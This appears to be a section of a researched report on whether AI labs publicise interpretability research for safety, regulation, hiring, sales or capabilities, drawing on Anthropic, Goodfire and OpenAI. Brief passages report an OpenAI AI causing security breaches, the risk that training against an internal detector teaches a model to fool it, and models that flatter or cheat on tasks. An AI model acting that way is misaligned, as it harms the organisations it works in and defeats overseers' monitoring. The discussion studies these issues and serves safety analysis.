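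Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A coordinated slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead, and Amodei presented it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere executive can propose rules that happen to favour the company.

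The details of legislation give more grounds for caution than the essays do. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. He considered it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden so much state law that he didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he also complained that Amodei asserts in his essays, more than he argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

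In his November essay, Amodei is unusually open about the connection between reputation and safety. He wants Anthropic to set an example and to use "market-like forces", including the preferences of recruits, customers and the media, to make other companies follow. In his account, a good reputation is part of how Anthropic reduces risk. A publicity campaign for interpretability would therefore be consistent with his safety strategy, which makes the two motives even harder to separate. Critics can test his account by checking whether rivals copy the practices that win Anthropic praise.

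### Interpretability in Anthropic's safety policy

A company's formal policies are better evidence of its commitments than an executive's essay, which doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, describes how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. The original version divided models into AI Safety Levels according to how dangerous they were. Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for level 4, but said they might include using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave in certain catastrophic ways.

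Amodei's 2025 essay predicted that interpretability, which he compared to a brain scan, would probably become a key part of testing models at AI Safety Level 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force shortly after the essay, was "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Had Anthropic written Amodei's prediction into the policy, interpretability would have become a condition for releasing its most capable models.

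Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) no longer organises its recommendations around AI Safety Levels. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the industry-wide measures, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI call this the policy's most significant update yet and note that the old version contained a commitment to pause.

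In the new policy, Anthropic plans to assess Claude's behaviour systematically, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", by the time AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains the same line. The corresponding recommendation for the industry is that developers make a strong argument that their models don't have dangerous goals, but it doesn't specify that they use interpretability. This omission is consistent with Amodei's view that governments should not mandate particular tests.

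The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic calls its roadmap goals public goals and "not hard commitments". Since October, the line about interpretability has had no dated goal attached to it. Still, a written plan is stronger evidence than a demo, because employees and critics can ask whether the company carried it out. The plan would be even stronger evidence if Anthropic had to delay a release when the interpretability work was unfinished or its results were bad.

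### California, the European Union and the evidence of influence

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. This resembles the disclosure rule Amodei requested five months earlier, though the law lets developers choose their own tests. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily a legal duty.

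The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is another framework for assessing and reporting risks. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. A company could include interpretability results in the documents it prepares under either framework, which would make the research useful for compliance but wouldn't mean that lawmakers had designed the rules around interpretability.

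There is no public evidence that an interpretability showcase changed either text, or any other rule. Convincing evidence might be a draft that changed after officials saw a demo, or a legislator who credited one. The resemblance between SB 53 and Amodei's request is not enough, because he wrote in the same essay that Anthropic had already suggested transparency requirements to a California task force, and that the task force had itself mentioned some of the same ideas. If Anthropic influenced the law, it more likely did so through its ordinary policy submissions than through interpretability demos.

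Amodei published his essay while California was considering what to do about AI. A safety motive and regulatory signalling would both predict that timing, so it doesn't settle why he published it. Anthropic wrote a summary of its Golden Gate Bridge research for policymakers, but nothing shows that they acted on it.

The showcases have had some effect on people who write about policy. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, a policy commentator writes that Anthropic has "meaningfully moved the ball forward" on mechanistic interpretability, but suspects that people will never fully understand neural networks. The policy group ARI, in a brief for policymakers, similarly treats interpretability as useful but incomplete evidence about AI systems.

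### A venture firm and the "black box"

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, gave governments a very different account. In a 2023 briefing to the US president, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, it dismissed concerns that nobody understands how AI models reach their conclusions, claiming that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm did not specify which advancements it meant, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI.

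The claim was false. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this, and that the claim was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum and later acknowledged that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, called it "clearly incorrect", but said he had not proofread it and didn't care much about the issue. If Anyone Builds It reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

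Stephen Casper blamed this claim partly on Anthropic's publicity in May 2024. Others replied that Andreessen Horowitz was to blame, and one accused the firm of lying to governments rather than falling for hype. Casper accepted that the replies were basically fair but still thought it worth asking where officials and the public had got the idea.

The firm first made the claim in 2023, before Golden Gate Claude, the circuit-tracing papers and Amodei's essay, so none of that laboratory publicity can have caused it. Anthropic had publicised its SAE research on a one-layer model in October 2023, but success on so small a model could not reasonably have convinced an expert that the problem was solved for commercial models, and nobody has shown that the firm relied on that research.

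Andreessen Horowitz also had its own reasons to make the claim. It invests in technology companies, and its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, praised open-source AI and warned that "overbearing regulations" could hand leadership to China. If the black-box problem were solved, governments would have one less reason to regulate. The firm bears most of the blame because it made a specific false claim to governments and could easily have asked a researcher whether it was true. Laboratory publicity may have made the claim sound more plausible to people who knew little about the subject, but this is a guess.

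The same kind of research can support opposite requests to governments. Amodei argued that interpretability was promising but unfinished, so governments should require disclosure and give it more time to develop. Andreessen Horowitz argued that researchers had already solved the problem, so governments could stop worrying about it. A laboratory that publicises its successes can't control which argument reaches officials, so it has good reason to state the limitations in the announcement as well as in the paper.

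At least some officials doubted that the problem had gone away. In May 2024, the month Golden Gate Claude was released, a different UK parliamentary committee called the "black box" perhaps the most far-reaching challenge of AI, according to Wired-Gov.

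## Does visible interpretability research help laboratories hire?

Anthropic openly uses its interpretability research to recruit, so hiring is a much better documented motive than influencing legislation. But the documents don't show how many people applied because of a paper or a demo, or whether the company would have struggled to hire without one.

If interpretability papers only attract people to the interpretability team, hiring may explain why the team publicises its work, but not why the company wanted the team. Hiring could explain the research itself only if it brought the company other benefits, such as engineers who later help train commercial models or scientists who accept lower pay.

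### A third of a small field

In April 2024, a month before Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's interpretability team put a notice about jobs at the top of *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results. In it, Chris Olah and four colleagues estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Their team had 17 people, about a third of the total. It had hired ten people in 2023 and expected to grow substantially in 2024 and into 2025.

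The team writes these updates for specialists, so it was recruiting without a public demo. It made its ten hires of 2023 before the bridge demo existed. If all ten stayed, they made up more than half of the team, so Anthropic could attract interpretability researchers without a famous demo. It already had a reputation among specialists, though, and had publicised its work on a one-layer model in October 2023.

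The field has grown since then. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates its size at 100 to 200 full-time equivalents. Lindsey and colleagues listed 27 authors in March 2025, which gives a rough indication of the size of Anthropic's team. That would put Anthropic's share at between 14% and 27%, so its team may have grown while its share of the field shrank. But an author list can leave out team members and include people from other teams, and the two estimates of the field may not count the same jobs. Without comparable headcounts for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the figures can't show whether Anthropic recruits better than its rivals.

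### Golden Gate Claude in a job advertisement

Anthropic now refers job applicants to its interpretability showcases. Its early 2026 advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability* lists *Scaling Monosemanticity*, both circuit-tracing papers and a discussion on the Hard Fork podcast. One of the sample projects in *Research Engineer, Interpretability* is a steering system "conceptually similar to Golden Gate Claude but for safety research". Another version of the engineering advertisement also lists Amodei's 2025 essay, which itself mentions openings on the team, and a segment of the TV programme 60 Minutes, with a note on when to look out for a demonstration of the company's tools.

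Anthropic said in a recruiting thread on social media that most of its interpretability team had come from other fields, including physics, biology, neuroscience and data visualisation, so it has a practical reason to recruit widely. A physicist who never reads machine-learning papers might still hear a podcast about a chatbot that kept mentioning a bridge. Most people who enjoyed the chatbot could not do the job, but the demo cost little, so a few suitable applicants would be enough to justify it.

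Hiring may also rise after a showcase because of the result itself rather than the publicity, since a method that works on a small model creates jobs for people who can make it work on a large one. In a 2024 version of the engineering advertisement, Anthropic explained that its work on the one-layer model had turned superposition from an open research question into mainly an engineering problem, so it wanted engineers "now more than ever". After *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the company published a post and a video about the engineering difficulties, and wrote, "To continue making this progress, we need more engineers."

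The timing of the showcases is a poor test of the hiring motive, because almost anything the team published from 2023 to 2026 coincided with a recruitment drive. The team hired in 2023, planned to expand through 2024 and into 2025, and was still advertising in 2026.

The advertisements also somewhat support the idea that being open about failures helps Anthropic recruit, since the company wants research scientists who like writing up their results "even when they're null".

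### Do scientists accept lower pay to publish?

Delaney and colleagues' suggestion that publishing might save on wages comes from a 2004 study by the economist Scott Stern. He asked whether firms that let scientists pursue and publish their own research pay them less. Comparing average salaries could give the wrong answer, because these firms may also hire better scientists, who could earn more anywhere.

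Stern avoided the problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers each. In simplified form, he modelled each offer as

salary = a + b × s + other factors

Here a represents how highly employers in general value each scientist, so it differs from person to person. The variable s is 1 if the firm allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't, so b is how much the salary offered to the same person changes when the firm allows publishing.

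| | Offers that allow publishing | Offers that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger biologist | $90,000 and $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Weaker biologist | $60,000 | $70,000 and $70,000 |
| Average of the three offers | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Each biologist would have to give up $10,000 to publish, so b is −$10,000. The averages are still equal because the stronger biologist received more of the offers that allow publishing, so comparing averages makes publishing look free.

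Stern found that firms that embraced open science offered a given scientist less pay than other firms did. This discount remained when he left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person. It is also the net result of two opposing effects. Some scientists accept less pay because they enjoy publishing, but these firms may also get earlier access to useful discoveries and share the profits with their staff, which would raise pay.

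Later research suggests that the discount is far from universal. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) used data on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market. Some would hardly give up publishing at any price, but more than a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would have given it up for no extra pay. Candidates who considered themselves very able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also wanted higher pay in jobs that let them publish. This is compatible with Stern's result, because he compared different offers to the same person, while Sauermann and Roach compared different people.

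On this evidence, publishing helps laboratories recruit able scientists more than it helps them lower pay. Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence* describes a survey that asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest pay they would accept at firms that differed only in their publishing policies. It concludes that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. However, publishing researchers' best work also shows competitors whom to hire, and scientists who publish mainly to improve their prospects may later demand more money or leave. Sauermann and Roach's *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (2011) lists moving to a higher-paying job among the reasons scientists gave for publishing.

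Stern's method would suit AI companies well, because a strong candidate may have offers from several of them, but his result is harder to apply to them. He studied firms that differed in how much freedom they gave scientists, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some interpretability research. Anthropic also tells applicants that its staff work as one team on a few large projects, which is quite different from pursuing an individual research agenda. Someone who takes a pay cut to join Anthropic may do so for the chance to make AI safer, and have little interest in publishing.

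Advertised salaries show no obvious sign that interpretability researchers accept lower pay. In January 2026 Anthropic offered interpretability research scientists $315,000 to $560,000. Around the same time, it offered roughly $340,000 to $425,000 for research on reward models, which score another model's answers during training. By March the interpretability range had risen to $350,000 to $850,000. The ranges are too wide to test for a discount, since they may cover people with very different experience, and they exclude company shares. The increase may also reflect competition for AI researchers generally. Still, Anthropic would have had little reason to raise its maximum by half if plenty of excellent interpretability scientists were willing to work for less.

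### Habryka and Greenblatt on career capital

Interpretability research could also help a company hire for jobs outside the interpretability team. In October 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about this on the site with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

Habryka thought the main commercial incentive for mechanistic interpretability is that it prepares people for ordinary machine-learning engineering better than any other alignment research does. He was confident that a significant fraction of young alignment researchers choose it partly for that reason, since they can move into extremely well-paid work elsewhere if they lose interest in alignment or cannot find a job in it.

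Greenblatt replied that Habryka might be making either of two claims. One was that many people enter the field to gain skills for later jobs, which Greenblatt thought plausible or even likely. The other was that Anthropic and Google DeepMind fund interpretability to train future commercial staff, which he doubted. He pointed out that the claims have very different implications. Young researchers can choose interpretability to advance their careers even if their employer funds it entirely for safety.

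Habryka argued that companies like to support junior interpretability researchers because the work fits their existing hiring pipeline, they know how to judge it, and they think these researchers are more likely to end up making models more capable. One of his examples was the interpretability stream of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

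Greenblatt was sceptical that Google DeepMind supported Nanda's mentoring to find staff for other teams, and doubted that anyone there saw its interpretability hires this way. He allowed that such thinking might help fund the company's safety team as a whole, though he thought it would mostly be a mistake. He also found it plausible that Anthropic's interpretability team had this explicit motive when hiring juniors and interns. Habryka accepted that Nanda had unusual freedom, but argued that Google DeepMind would be less keen on the mentoring if it produced work that machine-learning researchers respected less.

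Anthropic's job advertisements support Habryka's point about skills. The company says in the one for engineers that training SAEs "looks a lot like model pretraining", the long first stage of building a language model. It also compares the infrastructure for steering to the systems that run models for customers. In the one for reward-model research, familiarity with interpretability counts in an applicant's favour. Someone who leaves the interpretability team would therefore have skills that other teams want.

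But the engineering advertisement is poor evidence for his account of the companies' motives. Anthropic uses the similarity to persuade experienced engineers to move into interpretability, the opposite of the move he describes. The job requires at least five to ten years of experience building software and pays $315,000 to $560,000 a year, so it is not a cheap way to train beginners. Junior positions and fellowships fit his argument better.

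Another participant suggested that Habryka might have cause and effect backwards, since people who already enjoy machine-learning engineering may choose interpretability because it resembles what they know. Under either explanation, the same applicants with engineering skills would appear, and a company could benefit from them without having funded interpretability to attract them.

### Neel Nanda's route to Google DeepMind

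Nanda's career shows how published research can attract someone to the field. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled hearing that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes and finding this "extremely depressing". He then came across Olah's work on image models, which had found neurons that detected curves and others that responded to pictures of Donald Trump. This made it seem possible to him that researchers could fully understand such systems. He later worked for Olah at Anthropic.

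This is a very clear case of research attracting a recruit, but the research was older than Anthropic, the employer that benefited. Nanda then moved to Google DeepMind. By his account, he joined as an individual researcher and came to lead its interpretability team more or less by accident, when the previous leader stepped down a few months later. Work that attracts people to a field helps every company that hires from that field, so any one company gains less by funding it.

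Nanda was drawn by scientific curiosity and the hope of doing something important. He also describes an obvious career advantage. In a separate 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who enter a small, fast-growing field can very quickly become some of its most experienced members, almost regardless of how good they are. This is a different kind of career capital from the engineering skills Habryka had in mind, and it shrinks as more people enter the field.

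He had mentored about 50 people over four years, by the interviewer's estimate, and the interviewer thought that seven of them, or about 14%, were now at frontier AI companies. Several more were in government or regulatory roles. These figures don't show how many of the seven would have got there without him, or how many work on interpretability. He also receives more emails than he can answer and directs people who ask for mentoring to MATS, so many people seem to want to learn from him.

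Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project to release the circuit-tracing tools. The team also publishes fellows' research alongside its own. For example, the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes fellows' work on a new way to train sparse autoencoders. A fellowship lets the company watch someone do research before offering a permanent job, and publication gives the fellow something to show other employers. This is good evidence that the programme can work as a hiring pipeline, but little evidence of how many fellows Anthropic hires or where in the company they end up.

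### Applications, rejected offers and transfers

The companies could settle much of this with records they probably already have. The simplest test would compare job applications before and after a showcase. Since applications to AI companies may be rising anyway, the comparison should include another safety team at the same company:

estimated effect = (rise in interpretability applications) − (rise in the other team's applications)

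Suppose monthly applications to the interpretability team rose from 200 to 320 after a demo, while applications to the other team rose from 200 to 260. The estimated effect would be 120 − 60 = 60 extra applications per month. But if the demo made the whole company more attractive, it also caused some of the other team's rise, and the estimate is too low. That would mean interpretability work also helps the company hire for other teams. Detecting this wider effect would require application figures from a competitor that released nothing at the time.

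A company could get cleaner evidence by showing a link to the demo to a random half of visitors to its careers page. Anthropic, which asks applicants why they want to work there, could also count how many mention interpretability, including applicants for unrelated jobs. Applicants tend to write what they think an employer wants to hear, so the count would be more convincing if the company compared it with anonymous interviews of staff and of candidates who declined its offers.

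More applications help a laboratory only if some of the extra applicants are good. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes research that used both applications and offers to study this at startups. Able graduates at startups earned roughly 20% less than their peers at established firms, and the startups had so many interested candidates that they could pick the most talented. An equivalent study of AI companies would follow people with competing offers and record the pay, the research each company let them publish, and which offer they rejected. It could then distinguish a desire to publish from a preference for a company that seems to take safety seriously.

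Data on internal transfers would help most in settling the dispute between Habryka and Greenblatt. If interpretability is a training ground for commercial work, its junior staff should move to product and pretraining teams more often than junior staff on other safety teams do. A high transfer rate would not prove that the company had planned it. Proving that would require records of budget discussions in which managers cited future transfers as a reason to fund the interpretability team.

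## Does interpretability bring in customers, investors or better models?

Interpretability has clearly attracted investors to Goodfire, a San Francisco startup whose whole business depends on it. It is much harder to tell whether interpretability attracts customers to Anthropic, because they have many other reasons to buy Claude. Visible interpretability work would benefit a company if it strengthened the brand or improved the product, even if it never prevented any harm.

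### Explaining a refused mortgage

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to "create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations for decisions. He told competitors who disliked this idea to invest more in interpretability themselves. He was partly giving rivals a selfish reason to do research that he thought the world needed, so the passage is weak evidence of a business plan. A month later Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools to everyone, which a company guarding an advantage would be unlikely to do. But outsiders couldn't use the tools on Claude, so only Anthropic could sell explanations of Claude's decisions.

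Amodei gave mortgage lending as an example, calling the opacity of AI models "literally a legal blocker" to using them there. He did not name a law, and different laws could require very different explanations. For example, a law could require a lender to tell every rejected applicant the true reasons for the refusal.

An attribution graph might show features for large debts and a short employment history leading to the answer "reject". But the lender would also need to know that the graph had not missed another route, such as one starting from the applicant's neighbourhood. In 2025, the graphs worked on about a quarter of the prompts that Anthropic's researchers tried. If the success rate were the same for loan applications, a lender that refused 1,000 people could give a partial explanation to about 250 of them. Each explanation would take a trained researcher an hour or two. AI agents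 could reduce the labour, but they would not recover the steps that the method misses.

A simpler option for the lender is to change one figure in the application and run the model again. If the answer changes to "accept" when the applicant's debts are lowered from $40,000 to $20,000, the lender can give the debts as a reason without looking inside the model. The lender can also use an ordinary scoring formula, in which the points for each item explain the decision. Interpretability would be more useful for auditing the model, such as by checking whether it infers an applicant's ethnicity from other details.

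There is no public evidence that Anthropic sells explanations of this kind to lenders. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, chief executive Eric Ho describes them as a future need. He writes that financial and medical users need tools to trace how a model reached an answer, and that such tools "may be key" to putting models into use.

In its medical work, Goodfire mostly sells scientific discoveries. When it announced a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, it suggested that models trained on biological data may have learned patterns that scientists don't know about, including new signs of disease. It has since reported finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease inside another company's model. A customer can check such a discovery in a laboratory, while a rejected borrower has no such way to check an explanation of the lender's decision.

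### Do people who read about Claude buy it?

The showcases won Anthropic coverage in The New York Times and Fortune and on Hard Fork. This coverage is good evidence of attention, but it would be evidence of commercial value only if people then bought more from Anthropic, paid higher prices or invested in it.

According to inter.capital, which promotes Anthropic to investors, "a steady cadence of published safety research" helped make Anthropic the default choice for customers in finance, law, defence and healthcare, because these customers check governance and explainability before they buy. This is a plausible account of how large organisations choose suppliers, but it comes from a promotional page that also credits Anthropic's legal structure and does not separate interpretability from other safety research.

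Other explanations of Anthropic's success are better supported. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. According to Azhar's analysis of Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026), more than 80% of the company's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Customers evidently move quickly to whatever works best, which leaves less room for brand loyalty.

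Futurum Group, which published *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms in the first half of 2026. Their leading measures of success were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Reputation could still have an effect, because a bank, for example, might consider only suppliers it trusts and then judge the one it chose by productivity.

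Anthropic treats reputation as financially important. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei's reputation is among the risks the company described to investors. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic presents its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company, and concluded that it played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If a reputation for safety were Anthropic's main attraction for investors, one would expect it to emphasize both.

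The timing of revenue is a rough test of whether interpretability brings in customers. In July 2026 Anthropic heavily promoted its paper comparing Claude's workings with a theory of consciousness. Its revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous three months, which was slow growth by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models, a problem with data retention and a strong competing model from OpenAI. The publicity may have helped, but people's opinions of the models seem to have mattered far more.

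A small effect could still be worth a lot. If publicity about interpretability raised Anthropic's revenue by 1%, it would bring in another $168 million a quarter. At the adjusted operating margin of 11% that Mowshowitz reports, about $18.5 million of that would be profit, or $74 million a year. That would pay 87 scientists $850,000 each, the most that Anthropic offered for interpretability research in March 2026, not counting their computing costs. Publicity could therefore pay for much of the research even though nobody could detect a 1% effect in revenue that grows by 45% in three months.

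Large customers often score competing suppliers before choosing one. Their scoresheets would show whether any of them gave points for interpretability and whether those points decided a contract. Surveys of trust would be less useful unless they asked what people had heard about each company's research, since someone may trust Anthropic because of its policies, its executives or a chatbot they like.

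### Goodfire's investors

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, when it was less than a year old. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the round, and Dataconomy (2025) names Anthropic among the other investors. In his essay that month, Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups, in a passage about how to speed up the field. He also thanked Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, for comments on a draft, and Ho later thanked Anthropic's Chris Olah for comments on his own essay. The companies' leading researchers already knew one another and broadly agreed that the subject was important. Speeding up the field was therefore probably a sincere reason for the investment, though Anthropic would also profit if Goodfire did well.

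Goodfire's first main product was Ember, a platform that lets customers examine and change features inside models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. According to Longterm Wiki, the amount of text it processed tripled every month after its launch in December 2024. Usage can easily triple from a small base, so this doesn't show that customers were paying much.

On 5 February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The investors it named in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* include Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Anthropic is not named, though the list ends with "and others". Goodfire said it was building tools to design AI models deliberately and to extract scientific knowledge from them. It wrote that its customers wanted "the ability to reliably design, edit, and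 debug models".

These investors were clearly paying for interpretability, but they may have been paying for what they expected it to become, since a young company's valuation depends mostly on expected sales. Their investment doesn't show that the methods already earn much money.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were investigating why its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire during the investigation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The acquisition price they explored was more than four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly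 interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. OpenAI may therefore have wanted particular people and ideas as much as a product.

Goodfire reportedly turned down $5 billion because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way. This could mean that the founders cared more about helping the whole field than about the money. If so, giving up that much money would be stronger evidence of their motives than any demo. It could also mean that they expected the company to be worth more later, which would make the refusal weak evidence of concern for safety.

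The two companies agreed to work together instead. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would independently evaluate OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Goodfire's researchers would work inside OpenAI and use their platform to analyse its models.

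*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's detailed terms, which describe a somewhat different job for Goodfire. Its main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, while Apollo Research is to publish two reports with its conclusions and the questions it could not answer. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

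Safety researchers criticised the programme as a whole. In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Goodfire's independence is especially open to doubt because it recently discussed selling itself to OpenAI, although OpenAI's rules for the programme do cover the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

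OpenAI approached Goodfire when it had a practical problem, and the arrangement serves OpenAI's own researchers first. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to use interpretability. A desire for good publicity cannot easily explain the talks, which were private, but it may explain why OpenAI presented debugging help as part of a programme of independent assessment.

The deal also casts doubt on the idea that Anthropic invested in Goodfire to get ahead of its rivals, since the startup now helps OpenAI understand its models. Anthropic may have had no say in this, but it is the kind of result Amodei asked for when he urged OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability.

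### Moon rockets and missiles

OpenAI could use the same help to make its models more capable. The October 2024 post that began the LessWrong discussion of rockets and interpretability argued that this is why the field receives so much support. A rocket that can reach a chosen part of the moon needs much the same technology as a missile that can reach a chosen city, so the United States had a military reason to fund lunar exploration. Similarly, researchers who study a model's internals may notice inefficiencies, and their employer can use these findings to build a better model. The researchers can believe that they are working purely on safety, but the author feared that their work would bring dangerous AI closer.

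The history only partly supports the analogy. Another participant pointed out that launch vehicles took less than half of the Apollo programme's budget, and that spacecraft cost about as much but were of little use for missiles. NASA also often adapted rockets the military already had. The post's author agreed that most of NASA's work had no direct use in war, but guessed that its budget would have been far smaller without the overlap. A third participant thought the government mainly wanted to impress neutral countries during the Cold War. On that view, the moon landing was itself a showcase, and the analogy supports branding as a motive better than it supports a hidden technical benefit.

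Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on SAEs in GPT-4, rejected the argument about AI. He didn't think anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. Gao had not closely studied Hyena, which the post's author had mentioned and which is designed to process long texts with less computation than standard language models. But he expected such designs to disappoint until somebody proved otherwise, and he warned against treating the papers that introduce new techniques as evidence that the techniques work. He also didn't think steering with SAEs was obviously more useful than other ways to steer a model.

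Gao thought that interpretability was popular because its projects were well defined and produced quick results. He called most research that might help to align very powerful AI "utterly soul grinding", but he often argues that more people should take on the harder problems.

Another participant replied that Olah's work had shaped how many researchers think about neural networks, much as a good textbook might, and had probably helped them build better ones. Gao doubted that these intuitions had mattered much. He added that work with widespread, hard-to-trace benefits usually gets too little funding, because whoever pays for it receives only a small share of the benefits. His funding argument is a good reply to the claim that companies fund interpretability for profit, but a weaker reply to the worry that the research speeds up AI, since knowledge that helps every company a little could still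 bring dangerous systems closer.

Ryan Greenblatt also doubted that direct commercial usefulness brought mechanistic interpretability much extra money, although he thought some investment in it might be a decent bet. Whether the work trains people for commercial jobs is a separate question.

Gao's claim about past results does not by itself refute the rocket argument, because executives can fund research in the hope that it will improve their models even if it never has. But the argument needs some evidence that they have this hope, and Gao's alternative explains why researchers like the field without assuming it. Amodei's phrase "unique advantage" is the best public evidence that a laboratory's leader had commercial hopes for interpretability, but he was referring mainly to explanations for customers rather than to making Claude more intelligent.

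### Better models since 2024

Gao expected interpretability to start helping with capabilities as it improved. By 2026, Goodfire had reported halving a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. A more accurate model is both safer and easier to sell. But the figure comes from Goodfire, the seller, and the company's announcement does not compare the method with ordinary ways of reducing hallucinations.

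Training a model against an internal detector may also teach it to fool the detector, the danger that made Amodei reluctant to train Claude on interpretability results. Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire discussed this problem in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They accepted that their techniques were immature and probably should not be used on the most advanced models yet. But they argued that AI is improving so quickly that researchers have to explore every possible route to controlling it, and that much depends on the details of the training.

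Goodfire also used interpretability to study the training data of Olmo, a family of models whose data and training methods are made public by Ai2, a nonprofit research institute. One stage of training, which teaches Olmo to prefer some answers to others, improved its general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire developed a method to predict which behaviours this training would strengthen or weaken before running it in full, and tested whether the method could trace a known problem to its source.

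One participant in the 2024 discussion had imagined that a company might make money in a similar way, by using interpretability to find the data that would most improve its benchmark scores. The participant thought this would be expensive, and that researchers could usually guess which data would help. The work on Olmo suggests that predicting the effects of training is useful when they are harder to guess, as with an unwanted side effect of otherwise successful training.

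Goodfire's staff see this later stage of training as their first big commercial opportunity. On the Latent Space podcast, they described making "surgical edits" to remove unwanted behaviour such as flattery or cheating on tasks. They also demonstrated steering a trillion-parameter model while it was running. Customers would pay for these repairs to make a model more reliable, which is a narrower benefit than making it more intelligent.

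None of these examples is a major advance in what the most capable models can do, so Gao's claim about capabilities is mostly still right. They do weaken the broader idea that interpretability has no practical value for building models. They came too late to explain why Anthropic made interpretability central when it was founded in 2021, unless its founders hoped for such results. OpenAI's work with Goodfire is more likely to produce a counterexample to Gao's claim, because it gives interpretability researchers access to a leading company's training runs. Outsiders might never hear of one, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

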